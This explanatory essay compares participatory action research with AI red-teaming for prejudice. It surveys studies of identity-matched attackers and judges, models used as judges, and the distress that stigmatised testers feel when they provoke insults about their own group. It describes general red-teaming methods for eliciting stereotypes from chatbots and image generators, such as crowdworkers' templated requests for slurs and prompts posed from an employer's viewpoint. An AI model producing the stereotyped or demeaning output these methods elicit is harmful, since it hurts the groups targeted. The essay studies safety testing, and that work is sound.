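# Participatory action research and the ethics of recruiting stigmatised people to test AI models

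## Participatory action research and AI red-teaming

In participatory action research (PAR), the people affected by a problem help choose the research question, do the study and act on the findings. Latin American researchers working with peasant and Indigenous organisations developed the approach in the 1970s, and public-health researchers later adopted it. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model produce harmful output so that the developer can record and fix the fault. Since about 2022, the companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have usually red-teamed their models before release.

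PAR and red-teaming overlap when developers test models for prejudice. A developer who wants to know whether a model produces stereotypes about disabled people, Muslims or gay men may recruit people from these groups to write prompts that elicit the stereotypes or to judge the model's responses. PAR researchers have long experience of institutions seeking what people know from having been badly treated. They have argued for decades about who should decide what in these arrangements, and what participants should get in return.

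### The origins of participatory action research

Action research came before participatory action research. Kurt Lewin, a German-Jewish psychologist who had emigrated to the United States, founded a centre for the study of group dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1944, while also studying religious and racial prejudice for the American Jewish Congress. In "Action Research and Minority Problems" (1946), Lewin proposed that research on relations between groups should lead to social action. He described the work as a spiral of planning a step, carrying it out, finding out what it did, and using the result to plan the next step.

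Some of Lewin's former doctoral students ran experiments between 1939 and 1946 at Harwood, a textile factory in Virginia. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017) re-examined those studies in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* and found that workers joined in group decisions, but that participation occurred only "to a certain degree".

The stronger idea of participation came from Latin America. Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator, held that poor adults learn by examining their own circumstances together with a teacher, and that a teacher who only hands them facts keeps them passive. Participatory Methods' *The participatory research of Orlando Fals Borda* reports that Fals Borda, a Colombian sociologist, shared this view of education as a route to self-consciousness. With an economist, another sociologist and a journalist, he founded La Rosca, a circle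 of researcher-activists who allied themselves with peasant and Indigenous organisations. One of La Rosca's early publications, in 1971, recovered knowledge that these allies already had. It was a treatise on Indigenous rights that Manuel Quintín Lame had written in 1939.

In April 1977 Fals Borda convened a four-day meeting of nearly 130 delegates in Cartagena, on Colombia's Caribbean coast. UNESCO Chair CBRSR's *Continuing the Cartagena Journey* records that he chose the region because the intellectual and economic elites of Bogotá left its African-Caribbean people out of their analysis. Torres Carrillo (2024), in *Génesis y legado de la investigación (acción) participativa*, treats the symposium as the public presentation of PAR. Rojas Guerra, in *La construcción de la IAP*, dates the groundwork to 1967–1977 and the name to the early 1980s. Díaz-Arévalo (2022) describes a turn in those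 years away from orthodox Marxism, previously La Rosca's main theoretical support, and towards participation as the basis of knowledge.

*Mapping key issues and useful theory* (Vincent, Harris and colleagues, 2025) defines PAR as research that involves the affected people throughout, in repeated cycles of action and reflection, and in which they analyse the results collectively. It distinguishes PAR from the use of participatory techniques at one stage of an otherwise ordinary study, which goes by names such as co-production or patient and public involvement. The distinction matters because institutions can easily adopt the techniques without sharing power. From the late 1970s, charities, United Nations agencies and the World Bank adopted participatory methods, and by the turn of the millennium critics were asking whether participation had become a "new tyranny". They worried about co-optation,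 in which an institution draws people into its own agenda while appearing to ask for theirs. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of participation", an early scale that runs from token consultation up to control by participants, addresses the same worry.

The most common form of participatory action research in public health is community-based participatory research (CBPR), in which researchers work in partnership with a community. The American public-health researcher Barbara Israel and three colleagues set out eight principles for it in 1998. Researchers treat the community as a unit of identity, build on its strengths, and work with it as a partner in every phase. This third principle distinguishes CBPR from a survey that only treats its respondents courteously. Researchers also combine knowledge with action for the benefit of all partners, who learn from one another and attend to inequality. They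 work in cycles, consider the social conditions of health as well as disease, and share the findings with everyone involved.

### One cycle of PAR

A PAR project repeats a cycle of question, inquiry, interpretation, action and review. The examples below come mostly from HIV research. *Participatory praxis as an imperative for health-related stigma research* (Sprague, Afifi and colleagues, 2019) collects several of them. It is an opinion piece in favour of participation, so its cases are successes and provide little evidence of how often projects succeed.

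A participatory action research group begins by agreeing on a question, so its members jointly decide what counts as the problem. MPact, an international network for the health of gay men and other men who have sex with men, ran a worldwide online survey in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Men from that population designed the survey. They asked about homophobia and health workers' attitudes as well as the use of HIV services, and found that homophobia and negative attitudes among health workers were associated with poorer access to those services. Their choice of questions gave advocates evidence to present when the World Health Organization wrote its guidelines.

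In the next stage, the inquiry, participants help decide how to collect the evidence, who will collect it and what protection people need. In Lebanon, staff of community organisations serving sex workers, prisoners, people who inject drugs and men who have sex with men took part in an HIV survey, and Sprague and colleagues credit them with keeping the harms of participation low. Community members may also do the fieldwork. Those who join the team because they share the experience under study are called peer researchers. People living with HIV have filled this role in American surveys of HIV stigma, as interviewers, trainers and project managers.

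In 2014 young people living with HIV in Kenya and Uganda surveyed others like themselves, along with health workers and policy-makers, about sexual and reproductive health services. In participatory action research, participants share the decision about what the evidence means. The survey found that health workers strongly influenced young people's sexual behaviour and their wish to have children, but that the information they volunteered was incomplete and increased stigma. This points towards changing what health workers say, though an outsider might have concluded that they should simply say more.

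The group then decides what to demand and from whom, and acts. In 2015 the young Ugandans used the findings to influence their Ministry of Health to add integrated HIV and reproductive services, health promotion and empowerment programmes to its package of care for adolescents. Participants then review what the action did and whether the original question was the right one, and the next cycle starts from their conclusions.

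Few projects share all of these decisions from the start, as Sprague and colleagues acknowledge. They place projects on a continuum from one-way communication by researchers to shared leadership, and they hold that a project that a university controls at first can move along it.

### Stigma, and why people distrust researchers

Sprague and colleagues use "stigma" to mean the loss of status and the social rejection that follow when others label people as different because of a condition or characteristic and treat them as undesirable. Stigma also affects people who are merely associated with the condition. Research can label people in this way, or cause them to lose status or be rejected.

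Recruiting sex workers or gay men for a study labels them as such, because it produces a list of participants, or at least gathers them in a room, and others can then identify them. Sprague and colleagues note that participants in repressive countries have risked prison, attack and death. Elsewhere, the more likely harm is exposure to family, neighbours or an employer.

Researchers who treat people as specimens give them reason to refuse to take part. In the best-known case, the United States Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972 and withheld treatment from them, including penicillin after it had become the standard cure. Most research does nothing like this, but it is common for researchers to collect accounts of suffering, publish and leave. People who have been through that a few times may reasonably see no point in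 taking part again, and Sprague and colleagues list this sense of futility, along with physical danger, as a reason for refusing.

Despite their distrust, American AIDS activists with no scientific training pushed their way into government-sponsored AIDS research and helped shape it. Vincent and colleagues would call this a "claimed" space of participation, which the affected people open and run themselves, unlike an "invited" one, which experts design and then ask others to enter.

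### One red-team exercise

The United States military coined the term red team for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games. The colour referred to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Security specialists borrowed the method to break into computer networks before criminals did, and AI companies borrowed it from those specialists. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that, for language models, the term now also covers provoking hateful or biased answers, including those an ordinary user might provoke by accident.

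*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of how organisations run these exercises. It was a joint project of Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit. The researchers interviewed 26 people between August 2023 and May 2024 and observed three public events: a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, a test of chatbots' answers about elections, and a session in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They recruited interviewees through their own networks and did not aim for a representative sample. The Alliance had also helped to host the DEF CON contest. The interviewees include engineers, auditors, academics, contracted testers and students, but no crowdworkers, so the study's findings about crowdwork come from people who commission or study it and from published papers.

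A red-teaming exercise starts with a harm policy, a statement of what the model should not produce. The policy can be very short. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to get its model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and let them decide what was harmful. The organisers at DEF CON instead gave participants 21 categories. Both approaches have drawbacks. One interviewee told Singh and colleagues that people who receive a list tend to rely on it and find only what it names. Another objected that telling a crowdworker what is right and wrong "erases their own values". The choice matters more when testing for prejudice than for something like leaked passwords, because everyone can recognise a leaked password but people disagree about what is fair or demeaning. Yet according to Gillespie and colleagues, AI companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful.

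The organiser then recruits testers. Singh and colleagues' interviewees described three kinds of expertise: knowledge of how models work, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and cultural expertise, meaning knowing from one's own life what a social group finds offensive. The organiser also decides how much testers may see. Most get the same chat window as the public, though a few also see the model's training data or internal design.

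Testers who write prompts are called attackers, though their prompts may look harmless. In Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that Google researchers and others launched in 2023, participants looked for innocent requests that made image generators produce harmful images. A request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon, for instance, produced racist stereotypes of Black people. Attackers read each answer and adjust their next prompt. Many draw on their own lives. A student at DEF CON, for example, asked about her small home town in India and got an answer so general that it could have described anywhere. Developers also automate prompt writing. Google DeepMind used one language model to write prompts for another, and tested roughly ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's crowdworkers had.

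Someone must then judge the outputs. The judge may be the attacker, as in Anthropic's exercise, or a second person who sees only the prompt and the output. One interviewee defined a model failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened", a definition that works well only when people agree. The judge's decision becomes a label on the prompt and output, and the developer keeps the resulting dataset of thousands of labelled pairs.

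The developer decides how to respond to a reported fault. Its staff look for more examples, measure how common the fault is and weigh it against others. They may adjust a filter, add hidden words to users' requests or train the model a little further. One interviewee thought that test results would hardly ever justify retraining a model from scratch, which costs millions of dollars. Fixes can also create new problems. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era, which most observers attributed to a hidden instruction that Google had added to make its images more diverse. Testers seldom learn what the developer did. An academic who had taken part in one exercise could not tell whether the developer had changed its filters or content policy in response, and Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told outside consultants what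 they had done about the problems reported.

### Four ways of engaging testers

Who the testers are depends largely on how the developer engages them. Some are the developer's own employees, such as the members of the AI red team that Microsoft set up in 2018. Employees know the technology and have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse the work. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information, may also stop them from raising a concern in public. Gillespie and colleagues also leave open the possibility that companies rely on their few minority employees to supply the point of view that the rest of the team lacks.

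Crowdworkers do small tasks online for a fee, often through a vendor in another country. Anthropic enlisted several hundred as both attackers and judges, without training them. To finish faster, some reused a single request, asking for an insulting term for a particular group that began with a particular letter, and changed the group and letter each time. Singh and colleagues consider such shortcuts inevitable when people try to live on low-paid tasks. Using a vendor also makes it harder to trace who did the work and to protect them.

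Developers hire outside experts for their specialist knowledge. OpenAI used more than 50 to test GPT-4, released in March 2023, and most came from cybersecurity or from teams that deal with abuse on online platforms. An academic who had tested models for several companies thought the arrangement was largely fair because she learned something from each job, but she added that she did not depend on the work for her living. A researcher who works on online violence against women said that companies often end up asking people in her field. Some contracted testers who noticed a safety problem did not tell the company that had hired them, because their non-disclosure agreements might then have barred them from writing about it later.

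More than 2,000 volunteers took part in a public event at DEF CON in August 2023, where they tried to make models from eight developers misbehave and scored points for each success. At a public event in Greenwood, the organisers, including the local group Black Tech Street, combined attacks on the models with practical tasks such as planning a business launch. Participants in such events received learning, company or a prize more often than wages, and their feelings were mixed. One student at DEF CON valued the chance to shift power over AI but also suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data". A participant in Greenwood thought most people there were beginners who needed a slower pace.

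Developers could find people with experience of stigma in any of these groups. Singh and colleagues observe that the industry has an obvious reason to look for cultural expertise among crowdworkers and volunteers, who are cheaper and easier to find than specialists. People recruited for their first-hand knowledge of prejudice are therefore most likely to work under the arrangements that offer the least security and influence.

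### Shared decisions and supplied inputs

On paper, a red-team exercise resembles a PAR cycle, in which people ask a question, gather evidence, interpret it and act on it. But in PAR the affected people share in each decision, including what to do next. A tester usually arrives after the developer has built the model and settled the harm policy, and leaves before the developer decides what to change. Most of Singh and colleagues' interviewees thought red-teaming worked best just before release, when the product and its uses are clear. That timing is sensible engineering, but it means that testers meet the model after the developer has made the main design choices.

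Singh and colleagues call this a power asymmetry and compare writing prompts to pressing the "report" button on a social media site. In both cases, the person's concern may be complicated, but the company receives a piece of labelled data. In Vincent and colleagues' terms, a red-team exercise is nearly always an invited space.

The contrast between PAR and red-teaming is not absolute. Red-teamers with open-ended instructions have a real say, prompt by prompt, in what counts as harmful. Much research described as participatory is tokenism, in which people are included for appearance but have no influence. Still, a PAR project that excludes participants from interpreting the findings has failed by its own standard, whereas a red-team exercise that excludes them may have gone as planned.

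Some testing also begins outside the companies. The news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton ran the election test that Singh and colleagues observed in January 2024. The organisers chose the subject and brought in experts, including state and local election officials, to rate answers from five models for bias, accuracy, completeness and harm. No developer wrote their harm policy, but they also had no power to alter the models. Gillespie and colleagues say that the useful findings of volunteer testing in general depend on the companies' goodwill, and the same is true of a test that outsiders design from start to finish.

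## Whether experience of a stereotype makes someone a better tester

Researchers give two reasons for recruiting people to test a model for prejudice against their own group. The noticing argument is that these people notice harms that others miss, because they have met the insults before, including politely worded ones. The standing argument is that they have a claim to judge how a model portrays them, whether or not they notice more than anyone else. The two are easy to conflate. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) makes both within a few lines, saying that lived experience is a form of expertise about hate speech and stereotypes, and that affected communities offer a "more legitimate signal" about offence against them.

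### What would count against each argument

If the noticing argument is right, in-group judges should find harms that out-group judges overlook in the same outputs. The argument fails if both groups pick out the same outputs, or if the in-group's extra findings are mistakes. But such mistakes are hard to identify because researchers often treat the in-group's verdict as correct. The out-group then misses things by definition, so no result could count against the argument.

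A fairer test needs correct answers that come from neither set of judges. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) describes such a test for emotions. People reported what they had felt when they wrote posts, and other people tried to work it out from the text. When the readers of each post voted, the in-group typically identified all the emotions the writer had reported, and the out-group identified half. The gap between individual readers was much smaller, with 60% identified in the in-group and 56% in the out-group. About the same proportion of each group's guesses were right, so the in-group did not catch more simply by guessing wildly. This is decent evidence that in-group readers notice more, but it concerns emotions rather than prejudice. Researchers could build a partial answer key for prejudice from coded insults that community organisations have already documented, then mix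 these with harmless outputs and see who spots them.

The standing argument is about who has the authority to judge. A tenant has a claim to be heard about the state of her flat even if a surveyor would find more faults in it. Similarly, if outsiders were shown to spot demeaning output just as well, there would be one less reason to hire in-group judges, but that would not settle who should decide whether a joke about blind people is acceptable. Participatory action research rests on a similar claim when it gives the affected people a share in interpreting the findings. The argument is weaker where evidence shows that members of a group disagree so much that two or three judges cannot speak for the rest.

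### The STAR study

STAR, from Google DeepMind and Google, tested the noticing argument for both judges and attackers. In January 2024, 313 people living in the United States produced and judged 8,360 dialogues with a proprietary language model. Of these people, 225 attacked the model and 286 judged at least one dialogue. Most did both, but no one judged a dialogue they had produced.

Software assembled each attacker's instructions from a template. The instructions specified a rule for the model to break, how aggressively to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. The attacker chose the topic. When the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. For each target group, members carried out half of the attacks and outsiders the other half.

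Two judges then rated whether each dialogue broke the rule, on a four-point scale from definitely to definitely not, and wrote down their reasons. For attacks on a group, the judges normally belonged to that group. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator from the same group read the dialogue and both explanations and gave a third verdict, and the researchers kept all three. Arbitrators rarely just sided with one judge. Many of their explanations were about what the rule meant, for example whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it.

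To measure the effect of the matching, the researchers also gave some dialogues to outsiders. In-group judges alone rated 59% of the dialogues about hate speech or stereotypes, out-group judges alone rated 24%, and both groups rated 17%.

| What Weidinger and colleagues measured | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who found a violation, hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
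| Judges who found a violation, stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attackers who got the model to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attackers who got the model to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

In-group judges found more hate speech, and the low p-value means that a difference at least this large would be unlikely if the groups did not really differ. The difference for stereotypes is small enough that it could be due to chance. This is a problem for the argument that experience helps testers notice harmful content, because stereotypes are usually subtler than hate speech and experience should help most with them.

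The judges' written reasons give more support to the idea that experience of a stereotype makes someone a better tester. In a sample the researchers read by hand, in-group judges more often objected when a dialogue alluded to their group indirectly or paid it a stereotyped compliment. Out-group judges more readily accepted a disclaimer or a refusal as enough to clear the model, though they also more often objected when it let a user's bigoted remark pass. The two groups seem to have been looking for somewhat different things, which similar totals could hide.

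For both rules combined, the paper's text gives violation rates of 45% for in-group judges and 30% for out-group judges, but its table gives 45% and 39%. The 30% may be a slip, though even 39% is puzzling, since pooling two rates of 41% should give 41%. The separate figures for each rule are safer to use.

The study design also limits what can be concluded from the judging results. Only 17% of the dialogues had both in-group and out-group judges, so most of the comparison is between different dialogues. The target groups also included White people and men. A White man judging an attack on White men counted as in-group, so the averages mix people who have long faced a stereotype with people who have rarely faced one.

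### Why the attacking results differ from the judging results

In-group attackers were not significantly more successful than out-group attackers. They did somewhat better at making the model break any rule and slightly worse at making it break the rule they had been assigned. This null result does not prove that the groups are equal, because the study could easily have missed a modest real advantage. To show that they were equal, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a difference they would ignore, and then rule out anything larger.

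The success rate may also be the wrong measure. Weidinger and colleagues expected testers to know the tropes that bigots use against the testers' own group, and so to write more realistic attacks. The success rate doesn't measure realism, since a realistic attack can fail and an attack can succeed by a method no real user would try. The detailed instructions may also have left little room for personal knowledge, and the researchers warn that such constraints may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise.

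There is little other evidence about attackers. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe how 20 Korean graduates used their experience of discrimination to devise attacks, but the study had no out-group attackers for comparison.

The evidence is therefore stronger for matching judges than for matching attackers. A developer that can recruit only a few members of a group should ask them to judge first. It should also treat attacking and judging as separate jobs, so that people can accept one and decline the other. If it wants people to write attacks on their own group, it needs a better reason than expecting more of the attacks to succeed. The argument that members have standing to judge how a model portrays their group does not provide one, because that standing does not extend to provoking the insults.

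### Identity and experience

Later studies of raters, people who score posts, prompts or images for harm, complicate the case for matching judges. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that whether in-group raters are stricter depends on the group. In the study, 828 Americans gave about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 machine-written social media posts, judging whether each post would be toxic to the group it mentioned. In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Overall, out-group raters called more posts toxic, whereas STAR might suggest that in-group raters are stricter.

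Suvarna and colleagues distinguish missed harm, which only the in-group sees, from amplified harm, which only the out-group sees. Amplified harm was more common for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people, while missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. So belonging to a group sometimes means recognising that a remark about it is harmless, and a developer that counts only the violations found will undervalue this. The researchers recommend in-group ratings as the "gold standard". That is reasonable if the in-group has standing to decide, but it is a choice about whose view counts, and the disagreements alone do not show which group is right.

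In image tests, raters from stereotyped groups flag some images that other raters pass, but fairly few. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, to rate 1,000 prompts and images from the Adversarial Nibbler challenge. They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each caught between 24 and 28 such cases among the 450 that concerned bias. White panels passed 17 that non-White panels flagged, so a test that used only White raters would have missed those cases without anyone knowing. The researchers had deliberately chosen images that split earlier reviewers, so the numbers would probably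 be lower in an ordinary sample.

Raters in that study also answered separately for themselves and for other people. Black raters were more likely than White raters to give the higher score, with a probability of 57% for harm to themselves and 53% for harm to others (50% would mean no difference). *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports a related pattern for gender, in which women gave higher harm scores than men on both questions, with a smaller gap between their two answers. How much a rater's identity matters therefore depends partly on whether the question asks about harm to the rater, which draws more directly on experience, or harm to someone else.

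A demographic category is also a rough guide to what someone has experienced. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Having experienced toxicity online was among the strongest personal predictors of a high rating, while race and ethnicity did not predict ratings on their own. All the personal traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the prompt explained 27%. This is a weak test of identity-matching, because the prompts covered many kinds of harm, most of them unrelated to the rater's own group. It does suggest that background matters less than people sometimes suppose when the subject is not prejudice.

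*Who and What?* (2026) similarly found that raters' reactions to a particular post predicted their toxicity ratings more reliably than demographics did. This is unsurprising, since one of the reactions was whether the post should be removed, which is nearly the same question as whether it is toxic. But having been a target of toxic comments also mattered, in combination with the rater's view of technology's effect on society.

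The two arguments for recruitment therefore imply different selection criteria. A developer that wants testers who notice more should ask applicants what they have experienced, rather than infer it from their stated ethnicity. If the developer is recruiting people for their standing, group membership is what matters, so a member who has escaped abuse still has a claim to be heard.

### Disagreement within a group

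Members of a group do not always agree, which is a difficulty for both arguments. For *DisaBench*, a Microsoft project, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) asked four people with experience of disability to judge 525 responses from three models, with two judges for each response. The pairs disagreed on 27.2% of the responses. Agreement was fairly good on physical danger and stereotyping and close to chance on pity. Someone with low vision lacks much of the knowledge that a person with agoraphobia has, and when the judges rated the prompts, each tended to give the highest harm scores to the categories closest to their own disability.

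A fifth person with red-teaming expertise settled the disputes, judging 57 responses harmful and 86 safe. These judgments raised the measured rate of harm from 17.5% of the agreed responses to 23.6% of all responses, so the choice of arbitrator can change the result considerably. STAR required arbitrators to belong to the targeted group, a rule the standing argument supports, whereas the Microsoft team chose its arbitrator for knowledge of red-teaming.

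Members of a stigmatised group can also judge prejudice differently depending on their nationality. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate social media comments for prejudice against disabled people. On a scale from 0 to 10, the Indian participants gave the prejudiced comments an average of 7.0 and the Americans 6.5, and the two groups' ratings of individual comments matched only moderately. The Indian participants' explanations focused more on the speaker's intention and on a wish to educate the speaker. A panel of disabled Americans would have standing to judge how a model treats disabled Americans, but a much weaker claim to decide for disabled people in India.

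### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and some ask a model to answer as a member of a particular group. If this worked, it would weaken the noticing argument, because developers could get the in-group's judgement without recruiting its members.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 freely downloadable models rate offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on a five-point scale. They compared the probability each model gave to each point with the spread of ratings from real people in each group. They measured distance as the share of ratings that would have to move for the two distributions to match, multiplied by the number of steps moved. When given no instruction about identity, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Among models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant,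 the extra distance from Black raters was equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step. The gap was about half as large among models with that training.

Telling the trained models to judge as a member of a minority group moved their ratings away from that group's real ratings, most strongly on offensiveness, while the same kind of instruction moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also found a demographic skew in models' content-moderation judgments. Raters from sub-Saharan Africa were among those the models matched least. Phutane and Vashistha found that American models overrated the harm in comments about disability and that Indian models tended to underrate it.

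Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, without asking the models to play a part, and checked the answer against ratings from at least 50 people from that group. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own ratings.

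A model can estimate a group's opinion more accurately than a few of its members can because small samples vary. Suppose 40% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's yes or no is an honest report of her own view but a poor estimate of that 40%, with an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Averaging five women's answers reduces the error to 0.048. A model that is always wrong by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, which is slightly lower than the error for five women but higher than the 0.024 for ten.

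These findings are compatible. Amin and colleagues compared genders, and Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no gap between men and women but the largest gaps between races. The tasks also differ, since estimating an average is easier than reproducing a whole spread of opinion. The noticing argument does not rest entirely on averages either, because an experienced tester may be valuable for catching the one allusion that most people, including most of her own group, would miss. Amin and colleagues do not claim that models have lived experience, and they say that people remain indispensable where legitimacy and participation matter in themselves. If their result extends to other groups, it would weaken the noticing argument but not the standing argument.

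### Whether automation can take over attacking

If attacking and judging are separate jobs, software might do the attacking. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work. The researchers prompted 23 models, in ten languages, to write roughly 650,000 short stories. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as a high income, and left the model to invent the rest. Other models extracted the characters' traits, and statistical tests picked out pairs that occurred together unusually often. A pair made the main list only if the trait appeared at least twice as often alongside the fixed characteristic as among characters in general. Ten of the models, for instance, disproportionately made high-income characters Jewish.

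No one had to write a hostile prompt, and the method found patterns that a human attacker would struggle to see, because a single story about a rich Jewish character doesn't show a pattern. The researchers then recruited 247 people in Britain to judge the 1,580 associations. Each read 50 associations as plain statements, without the stories, and said whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype. About 15% of the associations counted as harmful, and every model produced some of these.

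The judges were not matched to the groups, and 89.9% of them were White. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose a panel from a single country because they thought raters with opposing cultural assumptions would blur the results. STAR's researchers instead treated disagreement as information. Le Jeune and colleagues accept that their panel probably missed stereotypes that are harmful in places its members do not know. But because they found the associations separately from judging them, anyone can give the same list to a different panel without generating the stories again. For example, Jewish judges could assess the associations about Jewish people without anyone having to attack a model.

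The models themselves are a poor substitute for such a panel. Le Jeune and colleagues report that models and people agreed 77% of the time on whether an association was harmful or benign. The models underrated harm in associations involving education, income and religion, among others, and overrated it for gender. They also produced many of their harmful associations about education and income, so a model checking its own work would tend to underrate harm on subjects where it often produces it.

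Automatic prompting also has limits. StereoTales could find only associations among the 19 kinds of characteristic its researchers had listed, in stories of about 200 words. It would not have caught the response in the Microsoft study that told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found that giving an automated attacker an invented identity made its prompts more varied and more successful, but these personas fell far short of lived experience and were sometimes stereotypes themselves.

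The Microsoft team's method suggests a compromise. In five online workshops, more than 100 disabled people described failures they had encountered when using AI and four ways to elicit them. One was to ask from an employer's point of view, which elicited discriminatory reasoning that did not appear when a disabled person asked directly. Red-teamers and disability experts on the staff then wrote most of the prompts by hand. Software could produce many variations on such patterns, so most of the people who supplied the knowledge would never need to run an attack. Identity-matched judges would still have to read the stereotypes about their own group that the prompts elicited.

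## Psychological harm to testers and ways to reduce it

In identity-matched testing, people read, and often provoke, insults about a group they belong to. Kim and colleagues measured how this affected 20 people in South Korea who tried to make chatbots express prejudice against graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which Koreans call by the derogatory name *jibangdae*. Employers sometimes reject these graduates or rate them lower for the same work, and the graduates also face the stigma in friendships, dating and marriage. People can easily defend the prejudice because university places look like a reward for effort, although family income and where a student lives also affect who gets into a famous university.

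### The Korean study

The researchers advertised on two online forums, one for professionals and one for students, and warned readers that the study might involve offensive content about their education. They selected 20 people, aged 19 to 38, from the 117 who expressed interest. Applicants described times when the stereotype had upset them, to show that they had relevant experience. They also completed a Korean version of the Impact of Event Scale-Revised, a questionnaire about symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The researchers excluded the seven applicants who reported symptoms of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and told them where to find counselling.

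Each participant joined a video call of two to two and a half hours, which began with 20 minutes of training on AI bias and red-teaming. Participants then filled in a set of questionnaires and spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice. They could adapt template prompts that the researchers had written about unrelated subjects. After each attempt, they rated how harmful the answer was and explained their rating. They then filled in the same questionnaires again, along with one about how demanding the task had been. The call ended with a five-minute breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing.

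The researchers planned the protections with a certified counselling psychologist. Staff trained in counselling watched each participant for signs of distress and were ready to end the session. Participants could pause or stop at any time and still receive full payment, and one stopped ten minutes early. Kim and colleagues describe a breathing exercise as optional in one place and mandatory in another. In the debriefing, staff explained that discomfort was a natural response and gave out contact details for free counselling, which participants could request during the following week. No one reported lasting distress.

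Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. The questionnaires covered six outcomes, including stigma consciousness and collective self-esteem. Stigma consciousness is how much people expect others to judge them by a stereotype. Collective self-esteem is how highly people value their group and believe others value it.

| Outcome | Change after the task | Effect size (d) | p-value |
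|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

Here d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The last two values come from dividing the reported t statistics by the square root of 20. d measures how consistently people changed, not how many points they moved. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people felt more distressed afterwards.

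Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and found herself accepting the chatbot's insults. Others felt ashamed, drained or afraid that their future would turn out badly. Yet 14 participants said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop.

### What the measurements can support

Testing six outcomes increases the risk that at least one will look significant by luck. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.0083. The increases in distress, negative emotions and stigma consciousness pass this threshold, but the fall in collective self-esteem does not. Bonferroni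 is stricter than necessary when outcomes are related, as these probably are. However, the fall in collective self-esteem also fails Holm's more lenient method, which would require a p-value below 0.0167 for that result.

Kim and colleagues suggest that participants protected their individual self-esteem while their collective self-esteem (their view of their group's standing) fell, but the figures don't establish this contrast. Individual self-esteem also fell a little on average. Even if it had really fallen as much as collective self-esteem did, a study of 20 people would miss this about half the time, so participants may have been resilient or the study may have been too small to detect the harm.

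The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Participants may have felt worse because they had worked hard for 45 minutes; on average, they rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10. They may also have felt worse because they read insults, because the insults concerned their own group, or because they had provoked the insults themselves. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding three comparison groups. One group of regional university graduates could read the same answers without provoking them, and another could provoke factual errors instead. A third group, made up of Seoul university graduates, could provoke the same prejudice against regional graduates.

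Participants also answered the second set of questionnaires before the breathing exercise and debriefing, so their answers cannot show whether either one helped. The study is fairly strong evidence that people felt worse immediately after the task, but the researchers did not check later whether the effects lasted.

### How success hurt and refusals consoled

Participants succeeded when the chatbot insulted people like them. One said the answers had hurt her but she was proud of completing the attack, and another was angry that hers had worked so well. Some laughed at first, then stopped as the answers came closer to what people had said to them.

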